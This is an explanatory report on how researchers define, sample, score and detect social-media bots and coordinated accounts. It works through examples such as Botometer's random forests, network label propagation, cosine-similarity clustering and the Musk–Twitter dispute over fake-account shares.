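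Thousands of people then marched in Cologne on 16 and 23 February. At a later demonstration in Berlin, some carried signs reading "We are not bots", according to Global Voices (2019). *Record number of calls to the EU Parliament against upload filters*, published by the campaign group epicenter.works, reports that others telephoned their representatives because politicians had dismissed their emails as the work of bots or a "mob". On 23 March at least 150,000 people marched by Techdirt's count, and more than 200,000 by the campaign's. Both counts come from opponents of the directive, but the early marches had already shown that the opposition included thousands of real people. The Parliament adopted the directive on 26 March.

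The marches did not prove that every message was genuine. The Trichordist's *Did Google Astroturf Group Fail to Report Copyright Lobbying to Canadian Authorities?*, written by a supporter of the directive, accuses a Canadian group, OpenMedia, of flooding the Parliament with ready-made tweets, automated calls and fake emails. A ready-made email still expresses a voter's opinion if a real voter chose to send it. A politician's office could estimate how many emails came from real people by contacting a random sample of the senders, but not from the fact that they all used Gmail.

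The facts are more mixed in Mexico. Two days before a "Generation Z" march against crime and corruption in November 2025, officials gave a presentation describing the mobilisation as a paid digital campaign. According to Courthouse News, they counted 179 TikTok accounts and 359 Facebook groups, "which included bots", and put the spending by right-wing interests at about $4.9 million. President Claudia Sheinbaum called the protests "inorganic" and said that people abroad had orchestrated them (Ford, 2025, *Mexico*). Several thousand people still marched in Mexico City. The march ended with strong backing from older supporters of opposition parties (Verza, 2025, *Gen Z protests hit Mexico City as revolts over crime and corruption*).

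Sheinbaum may have been right about the promotion, but paid accounts can advertise a march that real people want to join. The count of accounts and groups doesn't measure how many Mexicans shared the marchers' anger. In August 2026 she claimed more broadly that when figures seem to show millions of people talking about a topic, they really come from bots (Monroy, 2026, *Sheinbaum Accuses AI and 'Bots' of Creating False Trends Against Her Administration*). A government that applied this rule to its critics could ignore any online criticism, however many people shared it.

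### Fake majorities and erased ones

People who ignore bots can also misjudge public opinion. During Kenya's protests against a 2024 finance bill, hashtags against the bill and the president drew millions of views and engagements. Pro-government hashtags soon appeared, and DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a suspicious network of accounts that seemed to be boosting hashtags artificially. Anyone who took such a network for ordinary Kenyans would have misjudged how much support the hashtags had.

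Failing to detect bots and mistaking people for bots can each reverse the apparent majority. Suppose 1,000 people post about a bill, 600 against it and 400 for it. If 300 undetected bots join the supporters, they appear to outnumber the opponents 700 to 600. If there are no bots but an observer wrongly dismisses 250 opponents as bots, the supporters again appear to be the majority, by 400 to 350.

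False accusations distort the count less when they fall evenly on both sides. If the observer had wrongly dismissed a quarter of each side, the opponents would still lead by 450 to 300, though the count would leave out 250 real people. Partisan suspicion is more dangerous because it removes people mainly from one side. An observer can also miss bots and dismiss real people at the same time. With 300 bots undetected among the supporters and 250 opponents dismissed, supporters would seem to lead by 700 to 350, even though most of the real people oppose the bill.

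## Deciding what counts as a bot and which accounts to collect

Before running a detector to count the bots in a debate, researchers must decide what counts as a bot and which accounts to examine. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers on bot accounts and found no agreed definition. "Social bot" sometimes meant any account run by an algorithm, sometimes meant only software that imitates people, and sometimes implied hostile intent. Ng and Carley (2025), in *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics*, list 18 academic definitions published between 2016 and 2024, which still range from "automated accounts" to "malicious automated agents".

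### Three definitions

Cresci and colleagues define a bot very broadly, as any account that is "totally or partially automated". Kai-Cheng Yang, known for his work on Botometer, uses nearly the same definition, as Zuckerman (2023) notes in *Kai-Cheng Yang the social bots are coming*. The definition concerns only how an account works, so researchers don't have to guess why its owner set it up. But it covers many ordinary users. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) ask whether someone who schedules tweets with TweetDeck, a widely used app, is a cyborg. They point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a user one.

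Ng and Carley define a bot as an automated account that carries out certain "mechanics" on a platform. It may create, distribute or collect content, or form and break relationships, for example by following and retweeting people. An account needs to do only some of these things. Ng and Carley leave purpose out of the definition because the same program can spread health updates or propaganda. They call a person's account a cyborg if the person uses a bot to post in bulk, but they don't settle whether a cyborg is a bot.

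Ng and Carley's results also rest on a definition different from their own. They labelled accounts with a detector called BotHunter, and the 2018 paper they cite for it defines bots as "malicious automated agents". A detector built with malicious accounts in mind may miss the harmless automation that Ng and Carley's definition includes.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, use the narrowest of the three definitions. They define a social bot as an account that pretends to be a human user and that malicious actors run automatically to manipulate public opinion. Automation alone therefore does not make an account a social bot. This definition comes closest to what people fear during an election, but outsiders can rarely observe an operator's purpose.

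The choice of definition can change the measured share of bots several times over. Suppose 1,000 accounts post about an election. Software fully controls 50 of them, including 20 that pose as voters to manipulate opinion and 30 that are openly automated news feeds. Another 100 belong to people who schedule or cross-post some of their messages. The bot share is 2% by Gallwitz and Kreil's definition and 15% by that of Cresci and colleagues. By Ng and Carley's definition, it is 5% if "automated account" means only a fully automated one, and 15% if it includes partly automated ones.

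In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol and colleagues trained a detector only on bots caught with decoy accounts and estimated that 9% of Twitter accounts were bots. The estimate rose to as much as 15% when they trained the detector on hand-labelled accounts, which included more sophisticated bots. They conclude that such estimates depend heavily on how researchers define a bot.

### Seven accounts under each definition

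The following table applies the three definitions to seven invented accounts.

| Account | Cresci and colleagues: any automation | Ng and Carley: automated actions on a platform | Gallwitz and Kreil: automation posing as a person to manipulate opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News feed** that posts headlines under the outlet's name | Bot | Bot | Not a bot |
| **Politician** whose app copies her Facebook posts to X | Bot | Unclear | Not a bot |
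| **Cyborg**: software posts as an invented voter, and a person answers some replies | Bot | Probably a bot | Probably a bot |
| **Paid troll** who types every post under a false name | Not a bot | Not a bot | Not a bot |
| **Hijacked account** from which software posts propaganda in the owner's name | Bot | Bot | Bot |
| **Language-model persona**: software writes as an invented voter, and a person approves each post | Bot | Probably a bot | Unclear |
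| **Activist** who retweets by hand all day | Not a bot | Not a bot | Not a bot |

The definitions clearly agree only on the hijacked account, the paid troll and the activist. Even the hijacked account would no longer count as a bot if the thief typed the posts by hand, although its followers would be just as deceived.

The share of bots is therefore a poor measure of deception, however accurate the detector. Even a perfect detector would not flag the paid troll or the activist, whichever definition of a bot it used. Under Cresci and colleagues' definition, it would flag the news feed and the politician, though neither deceives anyone.

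The politician's account also shows how a test can go wrong. Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts that cross-post through an app as human. Cresci and colleagues object that this inflates the false-positive rate of a detector designed to find partial automation. The two sides' dispute over audits of Botometer is partly about how to define a bot.

### Alternatives to "bot or human"

Cresci and colleagues prefer continuous scores to yes-or-no labels. Scoring accounts by their degree of automation would separate the politician from the news feed, but it would put the news feed at the top of the scale and the paid troll at the bottom. Existing bot scores also don't measure automation directly, so a score of 0.5 could mean that software writes half of the posts or that the detector can't tell. To measure automation, researchers would need training accounts for which they knew how much of the work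 software did, and outsiders seldom know that.

Sorting bots into several classes can record more information than placing them on a single scale. Stieglitz and colleagues sort them into six groups, by whether they imitate people and whether their intent is malicious, neutral or benign. The news feed is benign and doesn't imitate anyone, while the invented voters imitate people and are presumably malicious. Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest asking how an account works, what it does and what its owner uses it for. These questions help show where researchers disagree. Two researchers may agree that software runs an account but disagree about whether its purpose is harmful.

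Researchers can also derive the classes from the bots' behaviour. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) groups 3,389 bots on the discussion site Reddit by their timing, language, topics and communities into 18 types, including bots for moderation, gaming and politics. The types overlap a good deal. Their average silhouette score, which would be close to 1 for cleanly separated groups, was only 0.245. The method also doesn't find hidden bots, because it starts with accounts that Reddit users had already identified and rated as bots. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted covert ones.

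Another option is to classify accounts by whether they misrepresent who runs them, rather than by whether they are automated. This includes the paid troll, the hijacked account and the invented voters, and excludes the news feed, the politician and the activist. Some cases remain difficult. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, people volunteered their real profiles for political automation in Britain's 2017 general election. The names and the political support were real, but anyone who thought the owner had personally written a message was mistaken. Ordinary pseudonyms are also hard to classify, since many people have good reasons to hide their names.

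Cresci and colleagues report that some researchers want the field to put more effort into finding coordinated accounts. This approach would catch a group of paid trolls who post the same message, but it would miss a troll working alone and would also flag real campaigners who act together.

What researchers should look for depends on the purpose of the study. Those who want to know whether software pushed a hashtag up the trending list should look for automation. If the concern is whether voters were misled about who was speaking, researchers should look for false identities and should not report the result as a number of bots.

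### Choosing a sample

Most studies begin with a list of accounts that is easy to collect. Gallwitz and Kreil give the typical examples of everyone who follows certain accounts and everyone who has used certain hashtags or keywords. Other studies collect the people who reply to a candidate. People who use a hashtag usually want strangers to find their posts, a candidate's repliers include her angriest critics, and many followers never post. Because these populations differ, a bot share found among repliers can't be applied to followers, still less to voters.

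When Gallwitz and Kreil collected the followers of seven German parties in May 2019, they could include only the 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once, because Botometer can't score an account without tweets. A fake follower bought to make a party look popular can do that without tweeting, so this method misses some of the bots one would most expect to find on a follower list.

Researchers sometimes can't identify the accounts they want to study and have to use a substitute. After taking over Twitter, Elon Musk polled its users on whether to reinstate Donald Trump and on whether Musk himself should step down as chief executive. Twitter doesn't reveal who votes in a poll, so *BotPercent* (2023) examined users who had liked, retweeted or commented on the two polls. It estimated that 8–14% of them were bots and concluded that bots could have changed the outcome.

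If 14% of the voters were bots, they could have changed the result of only one of the polls. The vote on Musk's job was 57.5% to 42.5%, so even if every bot had chosen the winning side, that side would still lead by 43.5 to 42.5 without them. The Trump vote was closer, at 51.8% to 48.2%, and removing the bots would reverse the result if at least 63% of them had voted with the majority. These calculations assume that bots were as common among voters as among accounts that liked or commented, which nobody outside the company could check.

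The date of collection matters as well. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) compared Twitter before and after Musk's purchase, but the researchers calculated all the bot scores after the purchase, when they could no longer score accounts that Twitter had banned or users had deleted. If Twitter had banned many bots in the meantime, the earlier period would appear to have had fewer bots than it did.

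Published estimates often come from samples of different groups of users. In his survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), Ferrara estimates that, on average, about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts engage in spam. But the studies he surveys include one of active English-language users and one of people discussing the 2016 US election, and an average across such different groups doesn't describe Twitter as a whole.

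### Accounts, posts and views

Even with a settled definition and a complete list of accounts, there are several ways to state how common bots are. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 accounts in a debate are bots. Each person posts 10 times and each bot posts 100 times. Each post by a person gets 100 views, and each post by a bot gets 10.

| | Bots | People | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounts** | 50 | 950 | 5% |
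| **Posts** | 5,000 | 9,500 | about 34% |
| **Views** | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |

In this debate, bots wrote a third of the posts but received one view in twenty. The share of posts helps in estimating how far bots could push a topic up a trending list, while the share of views is a better guide to what people saw.

Twitter's *Retrospective Review* of the 2016 US election identified 50,258 automated accounts that were linked to Russia and tweeted about the election. They made up 0.016% of all Twitter accounts but wrote about 1% of the election tweets, some 2.12 million. Twitter found that their tweets generated significantly fewer impressions, meaning that they appeared on fewer screens, compared with overall activity during the election. The share of tweets is more than 60 times the share of accounts, but the share of accounts is based on all Twitter accounts, most of which may never have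 mentioned the election, while the share of tweets is based only on election tweets. The ratio therefore doesn't show how active the bots were compared with people discussing the election.

Researchers often collect a random sample of posts and then count the accounts that wrote them, which can overrepresent frequent posters without anyone noticing. In a 1% sample of posts, an account that posts *n* times has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of appearing at least once. In the invented debate, that is 9.6% for each person and 63.4% for each bot. The sample would contain about 91 people and 32 bots, so bots would appear to be 26% of accounts when their true share is 5%. Even if a detector labeled every sampled account correctly, the estimate would still be 26%.

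### Musk's dispute with Twitter

The best-known dispute about bot numbers was largely about which accounts to count. In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. The company had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU) in the last quarter of 2021. These are accounts that log in on a given day through the website, a paid product or an app that can show advertisements, whether or not they post. There were 217 million on average, so fewer than 5% could still mean nearly 11 million false or spam accounts.

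Twitter (2022) explained its method in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter it drew thousands of mDAU accounts at random, and several trained reviewers judged each one independently, using private data such as contact information and registration details. They classed an account as false or spam if it broke any of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation. Because this test depended on rule violations rather than automation, it would exclude an automated news feed that followed the rules but could include a dozen fake profiles that someone ran by hand.

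Musk objected that Twitter checked only 100 accounts a day. In August he tweeted that the purchase should go ahead if the company provided "their method of sampling 100 accounts" and explained how it confirmed they were real, according to Fortune's *Musk says Twitter deal should proceed on original terms* (2022). His lawyers complained that 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users. Twitter (2022) replied to the court that it was an elementary error to judge a sample by its size relative to the population, and that the daily samples added up to about 9,000 accounts a quarter.

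Twitter was right about the sample size. For a random sample of *n* accounts of which a share *p* are false, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.05, that is 4.3 percentage points for 100 accounts but less than half a point for 9,000, and it would barely change if Twitter had ten times as many users. But the formula assumes random selection and correct verdicts from the reviewers, so Musk's questions about how Twitter chose and judged the accounts were better than his complaint about their number. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, the judge, McCormick (2022), called his data requests "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts from the last quarter of 2021 and documents showing how it had selected them.

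Musk's estimate covered a different population. His experts ran Botometer on data from Twitter's "firehose", a stream of public activity, and reported that a third of "visible accounts" in early July might be false or spam. From this they inferred that at least 10% of mDAU were false or spam. Twitter objected that the firehose included many accounts outside mDAU and left out most mDAU accounts, because most people who log in on a given day don't post. It also said that Botometer had earlier rated Musk as a likely bot.

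Both sides' percentages could have been correct. Suppose 1,000 accounts log in one day, 120 of them post, and 40 of those are spam. If the other 880 are genuine readers, spam accounts make up a third of the accounts that post but only 4% of daily users. Some of the 880 may not be genuine, but the firehose doesn't show how many.

Other analysts hired by Musk came closer to Twitter's figure. Cyabra, which later analysed the Georgia governor's race, estimated that 11% of all users were spam or bot accounts, and another firm estimated 5.3%. Twitter's lawyer told the court that neither figure supported Musk's claim that the true number was "wildly higher" than 5%, Reuters reported in *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022). Cyabra's estimate was more than double Twitter's, but the two were not directly comparable. Twitter's figure was a share of mDAU,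 which Cyabra's chief executive told CNN his company had been unable to estimate, according to Duffy and Fung's *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter*. He said that the company was about 80% confident in its result, and that its software would probably flag his own grandmother because she posts at odd hours and jumps between topics.

Musk completed the purchase before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on how many accounts were fake. In March 2026 a jury in a separate case found that two of his tweets from May 2022 had misled Twitter's investors. In the first he wrote that the deal was "temporarily on hold", and in the second that it could not move forward, citing a share of fake accounts above 20%, according to The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026). A judge later upheld the finding on the first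 tweet but found too little evidence that the second had caused investors a loss, according to The Next Web's *Judge upholds the verdict that Musk defrauded Twitter investors* (2026). The verdict doesn't establish the number of fake accounts.

People still compare bot shares calculated for different groups of accounts. Ng and Carley found that bots made up about 20% of users on average across seven collections of tweets, and 43% in the one on the 2020 US election. They describe the average as consistent with Musk's figure of 20%. But their collections contain people who posted about particular subjects, including two Marvel films and the coronavirus, whereas Musk was talking about Twitter as a whole, so the two numbers could match by coincidence.

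### Access to platform data

Researchers can choose only among the accounts they can collect. For years this mostly meant Twitter accounts, because Twitter offered free, large-scale access through its API, an interface that lets programs request data. Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote in 2018 that the limits of Facebook's API made it impossible to study bots there. Twitter's data were also incomplete, and the company dismissed outside studies by arguing that its API did not reflect what users saw.

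Much of this access ended in 2023. X stopped providing free data to researchers, and Reddit began charging for its API on 1 July. Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, an important tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) describes X's new prices as a high-cost paywall that hampers research on bots. Cresci and colleagues point out that researchers lost the means to collect new bots and train detectors on them, while bot operators were largely unaffected. Operators don't need the API because they can run accounts from cheap or virtual phones.

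The European Union's Digital Services Act helps researchers somewhat by requiring large platforms to provide data in response to reasonable requests, and TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programmes for this. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cresci and colleagues describe these programmes as far more limited than the old access, with strict and opaque reviews of applications. Such reviews are a particular obstacle during elections and protests, because researchers can't apply in advance to study a hashtag that nobody has used yet.

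Studies published in 2026 suggest that researchers still work around the closures. Elmas used older Twitter data, as did Li and colleagues. Sun and colleagues took Reddit data running to 2025 from a public archive, and Biro and colleagues captured live TikTok comments. Newer networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon are more open, but Cresci and colleagues caution that they have fewer users and that their accounts are hard to label reliably.

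## How detectors score accounts and find groups

Researchers can judge each account they have collected by its own behaviour, its connections, or its similarity to other accounts. These approaches need different data and make different mistakes. Only comparing accounts with one another can expose a group whose members each look ordinary.

### Activity rules

The simplest detectors apply a rule to a single number. A common rule flags any account that averages at least 50 posts a day. Anyone can check the result by dividing the account's posts by the number of days.

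Fifty posts a day is one every 19 minutes over 16 waking hours. A rule that flags accounts at that rate could flag someone who spends an evening retweeting during a televised debate. It would also miss some bots. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes @big_ben_clock, an openly automated account that tweets once an hour, or only 24 times a day. An operator can also stay under the limit by spreading 5,000 daily posts over 1,000 accounts, at five each.

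An account's average posting rate also depends on the period measured. An account that posts 1,000 times during a 20-day protest and not at all during the rest of the year averages 50 posts a day over the protest but fewer than three a day over the year.

Other rules flag accounts whose activity changes suddenly. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) reports that the European Digital Media Observatory found pro-Russian profiles that were inactive before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and extremely active right after it. The observatory considered them suspicious, but a fair test would also count the dormant pro-Ukrainian accounts that became active that week.

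### How Botometer computed a score

Botometer replaced the single rule with many learned ones. Version 4, released in 2020, first fetched an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it. It converted these and the account's profile into more than a thousand numbers, called features. The features described the account's profile (such as its age), its contacts, and its network of retweets and mentions, as well as the timing, language (such as the number of adjectives) and sentiment of its tweets.

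Botometer then passed the features to decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the account follows more than ten times as many accounts as follow it. If so, the next might be whether the gaps between its tweets are nearly equal. If they are, the tree could classify the account as a bot.

To build a decision tree, a program tries many questions on labelled accounts and keeps the one that best separates bots from humans. A common measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. For a group of 50 bots and 50 humans, it is 0.5. If a question splits them into one group of 45 bots and 5 humans and another of 5 bots and 45 humans, the impurity of each group is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The program then searches for the best question to split each group again.

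A single decision tree tends to fit the quirks of its training accounts. A random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, each grown from a different random sample of the accounts, with a random selection of features available at each question. Botometer's forests had 100 trees each, and the raw score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot, so 63 trees gave a score of 0.63. But all the trees were trained on the same set of labels, so a systematic error in the labels could cause most of them to make the same mistakes.

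Early versions used a single forest for all kinds of bot. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020), Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues found that different features helped identify different kinds of bot: the use of adjectives for traditional spammers, sentiment for political spambots, and lopsided follow counts for fake followers. Human accounts were more alike than bots were. Version 4 therefore had six specialised forests, for fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, financial bots, "astroturf" accounts that fake grassroots political support, and all other bots. It also had a general forest that covered all types together.

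To combine the forests' scores, version 4 subtracted the general forest's score from 1 and compared the result with the highest specialised score. If the general forest gave 0.30, the result was 0.70. A highest specialised score of 0.69 would be lower than that, so the account would keep its general score of 0.30. A specialised score of 0.71 would be higher and would become the account's score. A change of 0.02 in one forest's score could therefore move the final score by 0.41, so a borderline account might look human one week and automated the next.

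Taking the highest score helps to catch unfamiliar bots, because an account has to resemble only one known type. In tests on unfamiliar collections of accounts, average recall rose from 42% to 84%, and precision rose by less. Taking the highest score also gives a human more chances to resemble a bot. If each of six forests independently gave high scores to 2% of humans, about 11% of humans (1 − 0.98⁶) would get at least one high score. Real forests make overlapping mistakes, and the general forest can outvote them, so the true figure should be lower.

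The last step in the published method is calibration, which converts a raw score *s* into an estimated probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)). The developers choose *a* and *b* to fit the labelled accounts. Calibration changes the scores but not the order of the accounts. The estimate assumes that bots are as common as they are in the training data, so Botometer also reported a separate automation probability. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, describe version 4's scores as calibrated, but Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues wrote that they left calibration out of the public service because the scores already matched the labels well. The warning against reading a raw score as a probability therefore applies to version 4 too.

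Botometer was less accurate for inactive accounts, which provide little evidence, and for accounts unlike those in its training data. Its language and sentiment features were designed for English and were meaningless for other languages. Yang and colleagues recommend a separate language-independent score for accounts that post in other languages. Using the standard score to study protests in Hong Kong or Catalonia would have added avoidable errors.

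### Botometer after 2023

Fetching 200 tweets for each of the 2.8 million accounts in Bessi and Ferrara's election data would have taken about 65 days, because Twitter limited each access key to 43,200 accounts a day. BotometerLite, which used only profile information, could score 8.6 million accounts a day and would have finished in under eight hours. Each collected tweet also included its author's profile at that moment, so researchers could score accounts as they had been then. BotometerLite was somewhat less accurate because it did not examine what an account had posted.

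BotometerLite outlasted the full version of Botometer. After Twitter ended free data access, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) put the service into archival mode. Its successor, Botometer X, looks up BotometerLite scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. These stored scores therefore don't cover accounts created for the 2024 or 2026 US elections, and an account sold since 2023 keeps the score it had under its former owner. Users can also calculate new scores if they obtain and supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*.

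Researchers still build similar detectors for other platforms. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining Network Analysis and Deep Learning*, Badami, Mateos and colleagues (2026) collected Instagram comments on the leaders of Britain's three main parties around the 2024 election. They combined two random forests with a model for detecting machine-written text, giving more weight to the models that did better in tests. They concluded that bots were present but did not dominate the discussion.

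Labelled Instagram bots were scarce, so Badami and colleagues trained one forest on fake accounts instead, reasoning that all harmful bots have fake identities. Even if they do, not every fake account is a bot, so the forest may classify paid trolls as bots.

### Scoring accounts by their connections

Network-based detectors use an account's connections as evidence. Early methods assumed that bots mostly connect to bots and people to people, so a few accounts already known to be bots or people could be used to classify the accounts connected to them.

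In the following invented network, A is a known human with a score of 0 and E is a known bot with a score of 1. The other three accounts are unknown and start at 0.5. In each round, every unknown account's score becomes the average of its neighbours' scores from the round before.

| Account | Neighbours | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (known human)** | B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
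| **B** | A, C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| **C** | A, B, D | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| **D** | C, E | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **E (known bot)** | D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag D. But D may be a journalist who follows E in order to write about bots. If D is a bot, its operator can avoid the flag by gaining one connection to A, which lowers D's final score to 0.38. Such connections are not hard to get. Yang, Varol and colleagues describe bots that gained followers even among programmers by posting about topics that interested them.

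Replies are less reliable than follows as evidence that two accounts are alike. During an election, people often reply to accounts they despise, so a detector that treats replies as a sign of similarity may give high bot scores to a bot's fiercest critics.

Newer detectors learn from labelled examples how much each connection should count. Many use graph neural networks, which combine an account's features with those of its neighbours, the accounts it is connected to. Repeating this step adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. These models can use profiles, text and connections together, but it is often hard to explain why they flagged a particular account.

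*Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (Ran, Xiao and Xu, 2025) proposes a method that is easier to inspect. It lists 30 patterns in which an account and two others can follow one another, then subdivides them into 114 by whether the other two are bots or humans. For each pattern, the method compares how often it occurs around bots and around humans, then multiplies the ratios for the different patterns. If a pattern occurs around 30% of bots and 5% of humans, finding it makes the odds that the account is a bot six times higher. Multiplying assumes that the patterns are independent given the account's type, but one popular neighbour can appear in many patterns, so the method may count the same evidence repeatedly.

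Ran and colleagues also calculate the most that any one pattern could achieve. If the pattern occurs around a share *p*₁ of bots and *p*₂ of humans, a detector that uses it perfectly ranks a random bot above a random human with probability ½ + (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)/2, counting ties as half. With shares of 30% and 5%, that is about 67%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The limit exists because the pattern gives no information about accounts that lack it. A network detector is similarly weak on new accounts with few connections, which are common in a protest's first days.

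### Finding groups by what they share

A group of hired people can push the same links without looking automated, and each account may seem genuine on its own. Group detection therefore looks for accounts that are suspiciously similar to each other. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure that needs no labelled bots. Researchers connect each account to the items it has shared, calculate how similar every pair of accounts is, keep the most similar pairs and identify the clusters they form.

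When accounts are compared by the web links they share, rare links should count for more than popular ones. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) weights each item by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the item.

| Web link | Shared by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **1, a popular news story** | P, Q, R, S | 0.69 |
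| **2** | P, Q | 1.10 |
| **3** | P, Q | 1.10 |
| **4** | Q, R | 1.10 |
| **5** | S | 1.61 |

Researchers usually measure resemblance with cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions. To calculate it, they add up the squared weights of the links two accounts have in common, then divide by the product of the accounts' lengths. An account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. P and Q have links 1, 2 and 3 in common, so the sum is 0.69² + 1.10² + 1.10² = 2.89. Their lengths are 1.70 and 2.03, so their similarity is 2.89/(1.70 × 2.03) = 0.84.

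Q and R score 0.64. The other four pairs share only the news story and score between 0.14 and 0.22. Without the weights, R and S would have scored 0.50 because they share that story.

A cutoff of 0.7 leaves only P and Q connected. A cutoff of 0.6 also connects Q and R, so all three form one cluster, although P and R share only the news story. In a large network, chains like this can join people who barely resemble each other. Some researchers avoid a fixed cutoff by keeping the most similar 1% of pairs, but that connects some pairs even if nobody is coordinating.

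Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They reduced each image to a summary of its colours, so that slightly cropped or brightened copies still matched, and kept the most similar 1% of pairs. They found three clusters with 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. In two of the three case studies with bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human-like, so a detector that scored one account at a time would have missed them.

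Recent studies often combine several kinds of similarity between accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) merged five similarity networks and kept only groups of at least six users. This left 11 groups totalling 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 users who had any similarity to another. Researchers choose the cutoffs by judgement. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025) required a text similarity of 0.90 for English tweets but 0.95 for Spanish ones, because the Spanish tweets were more alike overall and the lower cutoff produced a much larger network. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also removed accounts that were not central enough in the network. Keeping only central accounts suits a campaign whose members all copy each other, but it could equally pick out a movement's most typical supporters.

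### Why a protest can look like a campaign

If 10,000 protesters all use the same slogan as their only hashtag, every pair has a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Giving popular hashtags less weight makes no difference, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Pacheco and colleagues name social movements as a case of coordination by authentic users. They also warn that share buttons on news websites produce identical messages from people who have never heard of one another.

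Requiring a minimum amount of evidence per account removes the simplest false alarms. Silva and colleagues required each account to have at least ten posts and ten different items of one kind, such as hashtags or web links. But this left only about 10,000 of their 152,000 accounts and removed about half of the accounts that platforms had tied to information operations. The filter would also miss a campaign that uses each account sparingly.

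Busy accounts cause a different problem, because they overlap by chance. To measure this, Silva and colleagues simulated shuffling the items among the accounts while roughly preserving how active each account was and how popular each item was. They repeated this 100,000 times and counted how often a pair's similarity was at least as high as in the real data. In data from a Cuban operation, the typical chance similarity between equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 would have flagged two real pairs that each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity at least that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

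Shuffling shows how much accounts would overlap if they chose their items independently of their interests. Protesters' choices do depend on their interests, so a detector that uses shuffling can still mistake a protest for a coordinated operation. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that shared interests can look like coordination. Their results also varied widely across nine operations, from near-perfect rankings to worse than guessing.

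Timing can help, but using it also requires an estimate of how ordinary people behave. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested whether accounts in 26 known operations acted on the same items unusually close together. They compared four definitions of chance. Under the definition most lenient towards ordinary users, which allowed for everyone reacting when an item goes viral, 36% of the cases they examined should have been easy to detect. Under a definition that allowed only for the period covered by the data, the figure was 84%. The lenient definition protects protesters who all respond to the same speech from being flagged, but it can also miss an operation that made the item popular.

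Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense groups in nearly every case, even when most of the accounts in a group had nothing to do with the operation, so a picture of a dense group is not evidence of a campaign.

Small groups are especially hard to find. For one standard test, Iannucci and colleagues show that the average signal between members must exceed √*n*/(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of accounts examined and *k* is the size of the group. The signal is the average of −ln *p* minus 1, where *p* is the probability that chance would produce timing at least as close. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs a signal above 1, which corresponds to a typical *p* of about 0.14. A group of 11 needs a signal above 10, or a typical *p* of about 0.00002. In theory, combining four independent kinds of evidence of equal strength would halve the required signal, but the benefit was smaller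 for real operations because different members took part in different activities.

### Checks that separate them

The best protection against flagging ordinary users is to look for behaviour that has few innocent explanations. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that took turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, while seeming to raise money from both sides. Ordinary supporters of a cause have no reason to do that. Identical long sequences of hashtags are also unlikely to arise by chance, though they can come from a shared tool. Before the 2018 US midterms, the largest cluster they found on one day had 404 accounts, all using an app to post calls for stricter gun laws. The accounts were coordinated and their posts were automated, but that doesn't show that the people behind them were fake.

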